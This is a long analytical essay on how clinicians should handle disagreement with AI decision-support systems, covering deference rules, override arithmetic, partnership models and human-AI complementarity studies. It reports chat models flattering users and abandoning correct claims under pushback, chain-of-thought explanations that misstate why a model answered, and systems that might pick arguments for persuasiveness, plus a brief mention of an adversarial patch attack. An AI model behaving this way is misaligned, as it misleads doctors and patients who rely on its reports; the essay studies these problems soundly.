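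Pozzi and colleagues argue that Dr Parker should not simply defer to PE-TER. The system can compare the patient's data with the outcomes of many similar patients, and may detect patterns that she would miss. But she can see how the patient is coping and hear what they are afraid of, some of which may not fit any category the system can process. Good average performance therefore doesn't make PE-TER an expert on everything that matters to this decision. Good performance is also hard to define here, because a treatment recommendation, unlike a diagnosis, often has no single correct answer to check it against.

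This is a weaker objection to deference than it seems. At one point Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER relied mainly on the scan. If it did, Dr Parker should not defer even under Lange's rule, which makes deference the default, because she has relevant evidence that the system lacked. But they also say that PE-TER can adjust its advice for patients who are likely to bleed. If it has already taken the bleeding history into account, Dr Parker can't cite that history as something it missed. Whether she should defer depends largely on which description is true, and a real doctor might not know.

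They object that overruling treats the output as something to accept or reject outright. Dr Parker might instead let PE-TER's recommendation prompt her to reconsider, and settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which was neither her own first plan nor the system's. A defender of overruling could reply that the approach allows this, since a right to depart from an output includes a right to depart from it partly. The approach's real weakness is that it doesn't help her choose.

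A compromise treatment can be worse than either of the original options. Under the equal weight view, peers who disagree should move their confidence towards the middle, but this doesn't mean they should choose the middle treatment. If Dr Parker became 50% confident that the clot needed a full dose and 50% confident that it needed no drug, a short course might be the worst choice, with some of the bleeding risk and too little protection. She would need a medical reason to think that a short course suited this patient.

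Finally, a second opinion could take too long, because treatment for an embolism works only if it is prompt. The second doctor might also recommend something else, such as drugs that dissolve the clot, and Dr Parker would then have three recommendations to choose from. Even if the two doctors agreed with each other, they would still disagree with PE-TER. The delay depends on the hospital, because a colleague on the same ward might need only a few minutes. The other difficulties are reasons not to expect certainty from a second opinion, but it could still help. A colleague who asked Dr Parker why she was so worried about bleeding could improve her decision even if he left it to her.

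### Sorting disagreements by kind

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard procedure for every disagreement. They think all three rules wrongly assume that someone has to resolve the conflict by finding out whether the doctor or the system has greater epistemic authority. Both may be wrong, or both partly right. What the doctor should do depends on where the disagreement comes from, and Pozzi and colleagues describe three possible sources.

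The doctor and the system may have used different evidence. If PE-TER had only the scan and Dr Parker has also talked to the patient, she should combine both sources of evidence. Or they may have weighed the same evidence differently. PE-TER might treat an old bleeding episode as a minor risk where she treats it as a major one, and there may be no agreed standard of acceptable risk to show which is right. The disagreement may also be about values. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's avoids the risk of a fatal clot and Dr Parker's avoids the risk of a fatal bleed. More data would not settle which danger the patient would rather face.

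An ordinary error can look like a real disagreement. Kempt and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees three patients at a breast clinic. For the first, she copies down the wrong treatment history, and the system's output differs from hers because it used the right one. For the second, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. In both cases the doctor should find the error and follow whichever side did not make it. The only true disagreement is over the third patient, where the system indicates early cancer and the doctor sees none. Kempt and colleagues call even this disagreement meaningful only if she can understand how the system might have reached its result. Checking for errors first would be sensible, because this is usually quick and can settle the dispute.

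The three sources of disagreement call for different responses. When the evidence differs, the doctor can gather more of it or repeat a test. When the dispute is about how much weight the evidence deserves, a specialist or the system's past results on similar patients may help. When it is about values, she should ask the patient. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, ask whether patients should be told that the doctor and the system disagree. Their example is a 68-year-old whose symptoms might come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and would send the patient home with a follow-up appointment, but the system recommends immediate admission. If the choice depends on how much risk the patient is willing to accept, the doctor should involve the patient, even though she may fear that disclosing the disagreement will damage the patient's trust.

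Sorting is difficult in practice, as Pozzi and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the more kinds of evidence a system processes, the harder it is for the doctor to tell which of them affected its recommendation. If PE-TER takes in the scan, the blood tests and the whole patient record, Dr Parker may be unable to tell whether it missed the bleeding history or gave it little weight. She would need at least a list of the system's inputs, and ideally a way to change one and see whether the recommendation changed.

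The proposal also fits treatment better than screening. Dr Parker can adjust a dose, delay a drug or order another test, whereas the German radiologist can only accept or reject an alert. She also makes that choice often enough for someone to measure whether her decisions improve the results.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who favoured formulas over clinical judgement, described the best case for departing from a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the formula, even if it is an excellent one. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it.

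A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because the formula did not use that fact, anyone can verify it, and its effect on the outcome is close to certain. For the radiologist, a recent biopsy that found only scar tissue in the flagged region comes close to meeting these conditions. The fold of tissue does not, because it was in the images that the software analysed and she has only her own impression that it is harmless.

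Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), warn that people find "broken legs", exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula, far too often. Almost every case has some unusual feature, and a person who already doubts a prediction can easily persuade herself that this feature will make it fail. Each exception may look reasonable on its own, so the problem shows only when someone compares, across many cases, how often the person's exceptions were right with how often the formula would have been.

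Some reasons for doubt also fall short of a broken leg because they lower confidence in the output without supporting the opposite conclusion. Suppose the woman has a type of implant that nobody has tested the software on, and the software's accuracy on such scans drops from 90% to 70%. The radiologist should trust it less, but if her own accuracy on these scans is 60%, she would still do better to follow it than overrule it.

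### How often an override must be right

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions between two options and gets 900 of them right. If a person overrides it, she necessarily chooses the other option. She turns a wrong answer into a right one whenever the system was wrong, and a right answer into a wrong one whenever it was right. If she overrides it *n* times and it was wrong in *c* of those cases, the number of correct final decisions is:

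900 + *c* − (*n* − *c*) = 900 + 2*c* − *n*

This is more than 900 only if *c* is more than half of *n*, so overriding helps only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

| Overrides | System was wrong | System was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 88% |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 90% |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 92% |

The person catches 30 of the system's 100 errors in each of the last three rows. If a hospital recorded only the errors its staff caught, the person who made 80 overrides would look as useful as the one who made 40, even though the 80 overrides made the results worse and the 40 improved them.

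Overrides are hard to get right even half the time, because the system is wrong in only one case out of ten. For an error to be more likely than not, a reason for overriding has to be more than nine times as common among the system's wrong answers as among its right ones. The reasons of the person who made 40 overrides met this threshold, since she overrode 30% of the wrong answers and about 1% of the right ones, a ratio of 27 to 1. The person who made 80 also overrode 30% of the wrong answers, but she overrode nearly 6% of the right ones, a ratio of only about 5 to 1. If the system were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 99 to 1. As systems improve, people therefore need better reasons to overrule them, even if their own skill stays the same.

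The same arithmetic shows how the rule of disagreement could help. Suppose the person who wanted to make 80 overrides had to get a colleague's support for each one. If the colleague supported 25 of the 30 good overrides and 10 of the 50 bad ones, she would make 35 overrides, and the final accuracy would be 91.5% instead of 88%. The clinic would need 80 second opinions to achieve this. If the colleague supported good and bad overrides at the same rate, the accuracy would stay below 90%, however many cases he reviewed.

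The calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine. About four in five of the alerts that German radiologists accepted did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. If the only aim were to classify the most scans correctly, the radiologists should have rejected all of those alerts. They were right not to, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. If it is nine times as bad, recalling a woman is the better choice whenever her chance of cancer is above 10%. A radiologist then needs to be more than 90% sure that a woman does not have cancer before rejecting an alert, but needs to be only just over 10% sure of cancer to recall a woman whose scan the software has tagged as normal.

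The target of one half also doesn't apply when there are more than two options. Dr Parker could be right that PE-TER's recommendation is wrong and still choose a treatment that is no better. With several options, overriding improves accuracy only if the person's choices are right more often than the system's in the cases she overrides. To find out whether its staff meet this standard, a clinic needs to know the outcomes of the cases in which they overrode the system, as well as how many there were.

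### When the machine gives way

The screening software gives the same classification however strongly the radiologist objects. If a user tells a chat model that its answer is wrong, however, the model may justify the answer, qualify it or withdraw it.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what happens in such exchanges. They wrote 210 questions across seven fields, including health, law and history. A third asked for facts, a third for explanations and a third for advice. After a model had answered, a scripted user challenged it. The challenges were of six types:

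- that the answer was false
- that it lacked evidence
- that the model was not competent
- that the answer contradicted established knowledge
- that the model had no right to give advice
- that its advice could cause harm

Each type came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, though not every type suited every question. The researchers ran the resulting 2,310 scenarios on 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. Another language model labelled each reply for what happened to the original claim, whom the reply treated as the authority, how it handled the user socially and what support it gave.

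The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies to users' challenges. They softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. But 85% of replies validated the user, for example by praising the objection or apologising. About a third contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the original claim. An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. Stronger challenges drew more apologies, from 22.5% of replies to mild challenges to 42.4% for strong ones.

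How often models kept to their advice also depended on the type of challenge. They did so 9.4 percentage points more often than average when users questioned the evidence, and 6.7 points less often when users said the model was not qualified to advise. In 57% of replies about health advice, the model referred the user to an outside authority, often a doctor. That may be sensible for a patient, but it is little use to a doctor who wanted a second opinion.

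GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, and the differences between models did not correspond to how capable they were. Developers have since replaced several of the models in the study, so these figures may not hold for current ones. The labelling model and a human expert agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 71% of the replies they both labelled, although they agreed more closely on whether the model had kept or dropped it. Each conversation contained a single challenge, so users who keep pressing may get different results.

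The scripted user in Alnasser and colleagues' study objected whether or not the answer was right, so they did not try to judge which replies were appropriate. They checked the factual questions separately and estimated that about 96% of the first answers were correct. Since only about 4% were wrong, if models gave up more than 8% of their claims on those questions, most of the claims they gave up were correct.

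Such replies complicate Kempt and Nagel's argument that a system cannot be a peer. Their argument was about systems that gave no reasons and could not respond to any. A chat model gives reasons and sometimes revises its answer after an objection, as a colleague would. But a good colleague changes her mind because the objection is good. Some models dropped their claims even though the scripted users gave hardly any reasons, only statements such as "That's completely false".

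When a model withdraws an answer under pressure, that is evidence that the answer was wrong only if the model is more likely to withdraw a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 first answers are right, and that it withdraws 15% of both its right and wrong answers when users object. It will withdraw 135 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so a withdrawn answer is still 90% likely to be right, the same as before the user objected. Even if the model withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, it will withdraw 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so most of its withdrawals will be mistakes.

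If a doctor argues with a chat model until it agrees with her, she no longer has a disagreement to refer to a colleague, and a record of the final answer would show only that they agreed. To preserve this check, she could write down her own diagnosis first, ask the model for its diagnosis without revealing hers, and treat the model's initial answer as the second opinion. If she then wants to test an objection, she can present it to the model in a new conversation as somebody else's argument, and present the best argument for the other side in another conversation. If the model accepts both, its agreement with her objection is very little evidence about the patient.

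## What it takes for a machine to be a partner

Whether a chat model or a classifier can count as a partner depends on what partners in judgement do for each other.

### What partners owe each other

Suppose two radiologists at the German consensus conference disagree about a scan. They share the aim of finding cancers without recalling healthy women. They exchange reasons, and each will revise her view if the other's reasons are better. They are also answerable to each other. If one claims to have compared last year's images and hasn't, her colleague can hold it against her.

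A shared aim lets each partner assume that the other isn't hiding inconvenient evidence. Reasons give a partner something to check, though offering them has little point if neither partner would revise a judgement in response. Answerability matters most for what a partner cannot check. Koskinen reports a common distinction between trust and reliance: a person can betray someone's trust, but a thing that someone merely relies on can only disappoint them.

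Present systems meet few of these conditions:

| Condition | Screening software | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Imitates it | Imitates it |
| Exchange of reasons | Lacks it | Imitates it, and may partly meet it |
| Readiness to revise | Lacks it | Imitates it |
| Answerability | Lacks it | Lacks it |

Developers can build software that serves the radiologists' aim, but if the alert threshold doesn't suit their clinic, a person has to spot the mismatch. Developers also train chat models to produce replies that people rate highly, which may not be the replies that help users find the truth. A chat model is better at exchanging reasons. It can produce an argument that the radiologist had not thought of and take her answer into account in its next reply. A sound argument of this kind is more than imitation. The model's readiness to revise its claims is less impressive, since some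 of the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested dropped their claims when users gave hardly any reason.

No current AI system is answerable for its claims. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that anyone who makes a claim must answer for whether it is warranted. Generative AI cannot do this, so people must keep the authority to evaluate its output.

The same software could be a partner in one workplace but not in another, depending on how the employer arranges the work. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, found that clinicians made the final decision and were accountable for it. In finance, the system made the decision, and staff had to explain it and answer for it to customers. In management, the system's output became the default instruction, and one participant described a weekly visit to check that staff were following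 it.

### A partnership that is a useful fiction

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, accept that a machine cannot be socially responsible but propose treating it as a partner anyway. In their theory of epistemic quasi-partnerships, the partnership is a useful fiction. The system is a tool, but designers who think of it as a partner will better understand what information it should give its user.

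Dorsch and Moll imagine two hikers who disagree about which path to take at a crossroads. One knows only the terrain and the other only the navigation technology. Before changing her mind, the first hiker would want to hear her companion's reasons, how his answer would change if the facts were different, and how confident he is. Dorsch and Moll conclude that a system should supply reasons, counterfactuals and confidence. A screening system that did this might recommend a recall with 90% confidence because a mass has an irregular edge, and add that its confidence would fall to 40% if the edge were smooth.

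The fiction is meant to avoid two mistakes. One is relying on explanations of how a model works inside, which mostly help its developers. The other is designing a machine to seem human, which may lead people to trust it just because they favour things that look and talk like them.

Dorsch and Moll's evidence comes mainly from older experiments on predicting incomes. Participants saw details about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted how much that person earned. They could then switch to the prediction made by a model trained on such data. Researchers varied the explanation that came with the model's prediction, and in some studies they counted how often participants switched.

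Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared a statement of the model's confidence with a chart showing how much each detail contributed to the prediction. The confidence statement helped people more to follow the model when it was right and depart from it when it was wrong. But neither made their final predictions significantly more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Le and colleagues (2022) showed people what would change the model's confidence, for example that it would drop significantly if a married person were divorced. These people were more accurate and switched more often than those who saw no explanation.

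Studies conflict on whether if-then rules help people predict how a model will treat new cases. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) found that they did, but Hase and Bansal (2020) generated rules by the same method and found no significant improvement. The only possible explanation Dorsch and Moll can offer is that Ribeiro's team labelled the "if" and the "then" when displaying the rules, while Hase and Bansal did not.

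A larger problem is that switching and accuracy can both rise without anyone getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that people disagree with a model about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right about 60 of them:

| | Switched when the model was right (of 60) | Switched when it was wrong (of 40) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
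| An explanation that only persuades | 48 | 32 | 56 |
| An explanation that helps people discriminate | 48 | 8 | 80 |
| Always switching | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The explanation that only persuades improves accuracy because it makes people follow the model when they disagree with it, and in those cases the model is usually right. They would do better still if they always switched to the model's answer. Le and colleagues found more switching and higher accuracy, but those two results alone could come from either kind of explanation.

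Confidence is also an odd fit for the partner model. Dorsch and Moll count a machine's confidence as a reason for belief because an expert's confidence is one, and they describe switching as deference. So a radiologist who accepts an alert because the software is 90% confident is treating it as an authority. Reasons and counterfactuals suit the partner model better, because she can compare them with what she knows. But even a counterfactual may describe only the model. The finding about marriage shows that the model's confidence depends on marital status, but it doesn't show that divorce lowers income.

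Dorsch and Moll limit their proposal to systems whose predictions people can understand in human terms and whose confidence scores are reliable. They acknowledge that in a study by Ghai and colleagues, seeing a model's confidence made people with little knowledge of the subject more likely to endorse its predictions. They expect this to matter less in practice, since professional users know their field. A later experiment on diagnosing skin conditions gives them some support. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, including some written by language models. Lay participants became more inclined to accept the system's output uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

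But the same paper concludes from other studies that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Many explanations used in medicine may therefore be closer to the kind that only persuades.

### The person and the machine as one agent

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that AI systems can be experts, but in *Experts or Authorities?* they propose a closer union of person and machine. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and the things they use. If a person successfully appropriates a system, making it her own, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. A patient, for example, should then ask whether to trust the radiologist and her software together, rather than the software alone.

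Much depends on what it takes to make a system one's own. Philosophers already disagreed about this for ordinary scientific instruments, and Koskinen compares three of their positions. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble telescope, its computers and its scientists produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents, because only they can take the blame when something goes wrong. Palermos and Pritchard allow that a person and an instrument may form one agent if the person can monitor how the instrument is working. Andy Clark thinks continual monitoring is unnecessary and conflicts with the basic idea that a mind can extend into its tools, since people don't check their memories each time they use them.

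If Clark is right, a radiologist might make the software her own just by using it until she hardly notices it. But someone who uses a tool this way is also likely to adopt its mistakes. In 2018, Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. Anyone would notice an error that obvious in a mammogram report, but a baseless "suspicious" would look the same as a correct one.

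The monitoring requirement is safer but harder to meet. Koskinen argues that it doesn't fit AI systems whose processes are too complex for anyone, even their developers, to follow. A radiologist can still monitor results by learning which scans the software handles badly, watching for changes in how often it raises alerts, and comparing its output with evidence it did not have. Making a system one's own seems to require at least this much, and she would need the same information, time and standing that the capacity test requires.

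Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, warn that joining a person to an AI system can undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility instead of widening what she can do as an agent. The risk is probably greater with chat models. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that working with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people than to using an extension of oneself, though it is not quite either. Unlike a notebook, which contains only what its owner wrote in it, a chat model can give its user an opinion she has never held, and she may mistake it for her own.

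The idea of a hybrid agent helps answer a patient's question about whom to trust. It helps the radiologist much less when she and the software disagree, because both are parts of the same agent and one verdict still has to prevail. In the earlier example with independent errors, the software read 90% of difficult scans correctly and she read 70%. With only the two verdicts to go on, her best policy was to follow the software every time. The pair would then be right 90% of the time, as often as the software alone, so they would not achieve complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone.

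Ferrario and colleagues could reply that she contributes understanding, which they think expertise requires. That is plausible when she and the software agree on a scan, because she can explain the finding. But when she follows the software against her own reading, she doesn't understand why its result is right. The hybrid then has the software's accuracy without her understanding, in the cases where its authority matters most.

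Kapusta (2025) makes the bolder proposal of dividing authority between human and machine. The working paper, *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology*, describes AI as a "reasoning partner" and puts human authority on a scale from 0 to 1, with about 0.9 for ethical decisions, 0.6 for medical diagnosis and 0.3 for financial analysis. Kapusta acknowledges that these values are arbitrary, but better ones still wouldn't settle who decides a particular case. A clinic must either recall a woman after a scan or not, so someone has to turn the shares into a yes or a no.

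### What a partner should hold back

Designers can make it easier for the person to reach the decisive judgement by having the system withhold something. Three designs differ in what the radiologist gets and when:

| Design | What she gets | What the system withholds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasons | A classification and an explanation | Nothing | She may adopt the verdict before she has thought about the scan |
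| Evidence without a verdict | Points for and against cancer | Its classification | The choice of evidence may steer her, and she loses a useful verdict |
| Criticism of her draft | Objections to a view she has already recorded | Everything until she has committed herself | Objections to good drafts waste time or mislead her |

Timing can make a verdict with reasons less risky. Dorsch and Moll report that Ma and colleagues (2023) found people relied too much on a model's confidence when that was all they saw, but not when they also saw how accurate the model was relative to them, or when they saw its confidence only after making their own predictions.

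Giving a user evidence without a verdict is an old idea. QMR let a doctor propose a diagnosis and see which findings that diagnosis explained. A modern version could show the radiologist similar past scans and their biopsy results. Chen and colleagues (2023), another of the income studies, asked participants to think aloud and found that comparable cases led them to reason carefully about whether the model was right, while charts showing how much each detail contributed to the model's answer tended to anchor them to that answer.

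The design also resembles an ordinary web search. *Position* (2026) points out that search engines show users a list of competing sources, while chat models merge them into one authoritative-looking answer. Users who treat the model as an oracle let it decide which sources to believe.

Even when software shows evidence instead of a verdict, someone has to choose which evidence to show. Suppose the software finds 20 similar scans, 10 of which turned out to be cancer. If it displays only the four closest and all four were cancer, it has effectively given a verdict. Withholding a useful verdict can also harm patients. If the software is right 90% of the time and the evidence only improves the radiologist's accuracy from 70% to 80%, she would do better to see the verdict and follow it. Showing evidence alone makes most sense when no system has a proven advantage, or when the choice depends on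 what the patient wants.

The third design records the person's first view, so anyone can later count how often the criticism changed it. The German alert is a simple version of this design. It appears after the radiologist's own reading to challenge it, but it only marks a region and gives no argument. With a chat model, the challenge could include a question about whether she had considered an old scar or a recent infection.

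An objection is a useful warning only if the system objects to a larger share of wrong drafts than of correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that the system objects to 80 of those and to 90 of the 900 correct ones. Nearly half of its 170 objections then concern wrong drafts. If it objects to every draft, only a tenth of its objections do. The fact that it objected is then no evidence that a draft is wrong, and the user has to judge each objection on its merits.

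*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), by Collins and colleagues, argues that a good "thought partner" should understand its user, be understandable to its user, and know enough about the world for the two to have common ground. Collins and colleagues favour using behavioural science to build systems that model the user and the world and take uncertainty into account, rather than training large models on ever more human demonstrations and feedback. Such a system might learn that a particular radiologist often misses cancers in dense tissue, and question her drafts more often in those cases. That would make it a better critic than a system that treats all its users alike.

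None of the three conditions requires anyone to be answerable. The radiologist's colleagues are answerable, but Collins and colleagues' thought partner could meet all three conditions without being so. Kapusta later proposed making partnership more accountable by having the AI set out its reasoning and confidence in a fixed format. This may make the reasons easier to inspect, but it cannot guarantee that they are good or that they produced the answer.

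### Whether the reasons are the real ones

Partnership depends on exchanging reasons, and the main objection to machine partners is that this helps only if the system's reasons are good and are the real basis for its answer. Many chat models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* explains that these steps let the model do more computation and can make its answers more accurate. But the paper also cites several studies, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, which found that the steps are not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

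A clinic could test for this without looking inside the model. It could submit the notes on 200 patients, then submit them again with an added line saying that a senior colleague suspects cancer. Suppose the model's answer changes in 40 cases, but its stated reasoning mentions the colleague in only 10 of them. In the other 30, the reasoning leaves out the one thing the clinic changed. A doctor who read that reasoning would think the model had independently supported her colleague's suspicion, when the model had only repeated it.

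Some products hide the full chain of thought, have a smaller model summarise it, or show only labels such as "analysing". Even users who see a summary may be reading about steps that were a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

A chat model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. How much this matters depends on whether the user can check the reason. If the stated reason for recalling a woman is that a mass has an irregular edge, and the radiologist looks and sees one, the radiologist has a good reason to recall her, even if something else produced the answer. But suppose the stated reason is that a faint pattern of dots is typical of a rare cancer the radiologist has never seen. She cannot judge that herself, so she has to rely on the model's record. If the pattern did not affect the answer, even a good record gives her little reason to believe the claim about the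 dots.

People also tend to judge an explanation by how plausible it looks. Dorsch and Moll report that participants in a study by Weerts and colleagues (2019) took a chart explaining a model's prediction as support for the prediction when the chart seemed intuitive, and as a reason for doubt when it did not. This is sensible if the chart shows what actually drove the prediction, because odd reasons then suggest that the prediction may be wrong. If the chart doesn't show that, a plausible explanation can lead people to accept a bad prediction.

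Faithful explanations also don't guarantee that users will catch mistakes. A model may accurately report how it reached a wrong answer, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* finds no evidence that this leads people to reject the answer. It cites research in which specific explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. The paper would discourage asking models to give users reasons, and would have doctors rely on clinical studies instead, as they do when they prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

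This advice seems too strong when a doctor can check the reasons, since they may point her to something she missed. It is sound when she can't check them, but it gives up part of the partner model. Clinical studies can show her how often to believe the system, which is the evidence the authority model requires.

### When the system argues better than the person

Visible reasoning can also encourage deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues for how this happens but does not test the explanation experimentally. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a chat model seem to think. The paper does not claim that this alone makes people defer, since they know that humans think and still wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose. It argues that people defer when they also believe that the apparent thinker knows better than they do, and that computers' reputation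 for precision and objectivity encourages this belief.

Some doctors already reacted this way to older systems. In one study the paper describes, participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". A partner's reasons are supposed to help the listener find such errors, but these doctors had already assumed that the system was an authority.

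Even a user who weighs every argument carefully may be at a disadvantage if the system argues better than she does, because it might talk her out of a correct opinion without her noticing. Being persuaded is evidence for a conclusion only if the system persuades more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a chat model in 100 cases, the model is right in 60 of them, and it persuades her 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She will accept 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so the answers she accepts are right 60% of the time, the same as before she heard any arguments, although she will probably feel much surer of them.

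The skills that Collins and colleagues want in a thought partner could make this worse, because a system that understands its user can choose arguments for how well they will persuade her rather than how much they will help her. The doctor would still weigh the arguments and choose the diagnosis. But if the system could have talked her into either diagnosis, the outcome would depend on which one it argued for, and by the difference test her own view would not have been decisive.

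## How well people use the final judgement when they have it

Experiments can measure whether an AI system's output leads people to correct their mistakes or abandon correct opinions. Researchers typically give people a task, show them the system's output, let them give the final answer, and check that answer against the truth.

Over-reliance means following a system more than its reliability warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. A radiologist relies on her software too much if she accepts its alerts on a type of scan where it is usually wrong, and too little if she rejects good alerts because she dislikes computers. Researchers usually just count how often people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, but accepting a wrong output isn't always over-reliance. Suppose the software reads 95 of 100 scans correctly and the radiologist would read 70 correctly on her own. If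 she accepts every output, she will accept five wrong ones, but she could not have chosen a better policy unless she had some way of spotting those five.

### Why a study needs three conditions

To show that a pair achieves complementarity and beats both of its members, a study has to measure the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Three imaginary clinics show why:

| | Radiologists alone | Software alone | Both together |
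|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Clinic B | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Clinic C | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Only Clinic A achieves complementarity. In both A and B, accuracy rises from 70% to 80% when radiologists get the software, so a study that never tests the software alone will show the same improvement in both. But Clinic B would have been more accurate if it had always followed the software. In Clinic C, accuracy is 60% for the software alone and 80% when radiologists use it, so a study that never tests the radiologists alone will show an improvement, even though they would have reached 85% by ignoring the software.

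The randomised screening trial of 105,934 women compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. It therefore shows that the software helped, but not whether radiologists and software together did better than the software would have done alone. The result is still useful to a health service that must keep radiologists for legal or ethical reasons, but a defender of the authority model can't learn from it whether the radiologists' judgement added anything to the machine's.

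### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They selected 74 papers from 5,126. These described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, so the results come close to a direct test of how well people use the final judgement.

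The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, these would be a gain of about 6 points and a loss of about 2.

The results depended on the type of task, and even more on whether the person or the system was stronger. When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and system did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be chance. When the person was stronger, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the system was stronger,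 it did worse than the system alone by 0.54.

One team's experiments illustrate the last result. They used the same interface for two tasks, with software that was right 73% of the time in each:

| | People alone | Software alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible. Participants in the hotel study judged this poorly. For every 100 reviews, they must have introduced four more errors than they corrected by departing from the software's answers.

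But the software improved these participants' results by 14 points, compared with 9 for the bird-watchers. The participants did not achieve complementarity because they had to beat the software's 73% rather than their own 55%. Across the whole analysis, people also gained more from systems that were stronger than they were. As systems improve, people may therefore benefit more from them and still fall further short of what the systems would achieve alone.

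Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether humans and AI together did better than either alone. This result is disappointing for Dorsch and Moll's proposal, which calls for partner-like systems to provide both.

### What changed with generative AI

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the figures, and they will keep adding new studies. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (by 0.35).

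The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, the 9% that came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It is larger than the 2024 figure of 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown. The researchers themselves checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, and the agents may have misread some of the rest. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments used models that developers have since replaced.

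Unlike in 2024, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. As in Le and colleagues' income study, this gain could come from explanations that merely persuade people.

### Whether the doctor or the machine goes first

Designers who want to protect people's own judgement often have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Some saw the AI's analysis from the start. Others first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then gave those answers to the AI, which compared them with its own analysis and criticised both. Examiners marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing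 where each answer came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors improved in both arrangements, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher than the others. Neither group did better than the AI alone, but the study compared them with only 30 of the AI's unaided answers, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

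This seems to count against having doctors commit to their own answer before seeing the system's. One reason for caution is that doctors who tend to adopt whichever answer they see first will score better if they see a strong system's answer first. The same habit would hurt them in cases where the system was wrong, and average scores don't separate those cases from the rest.

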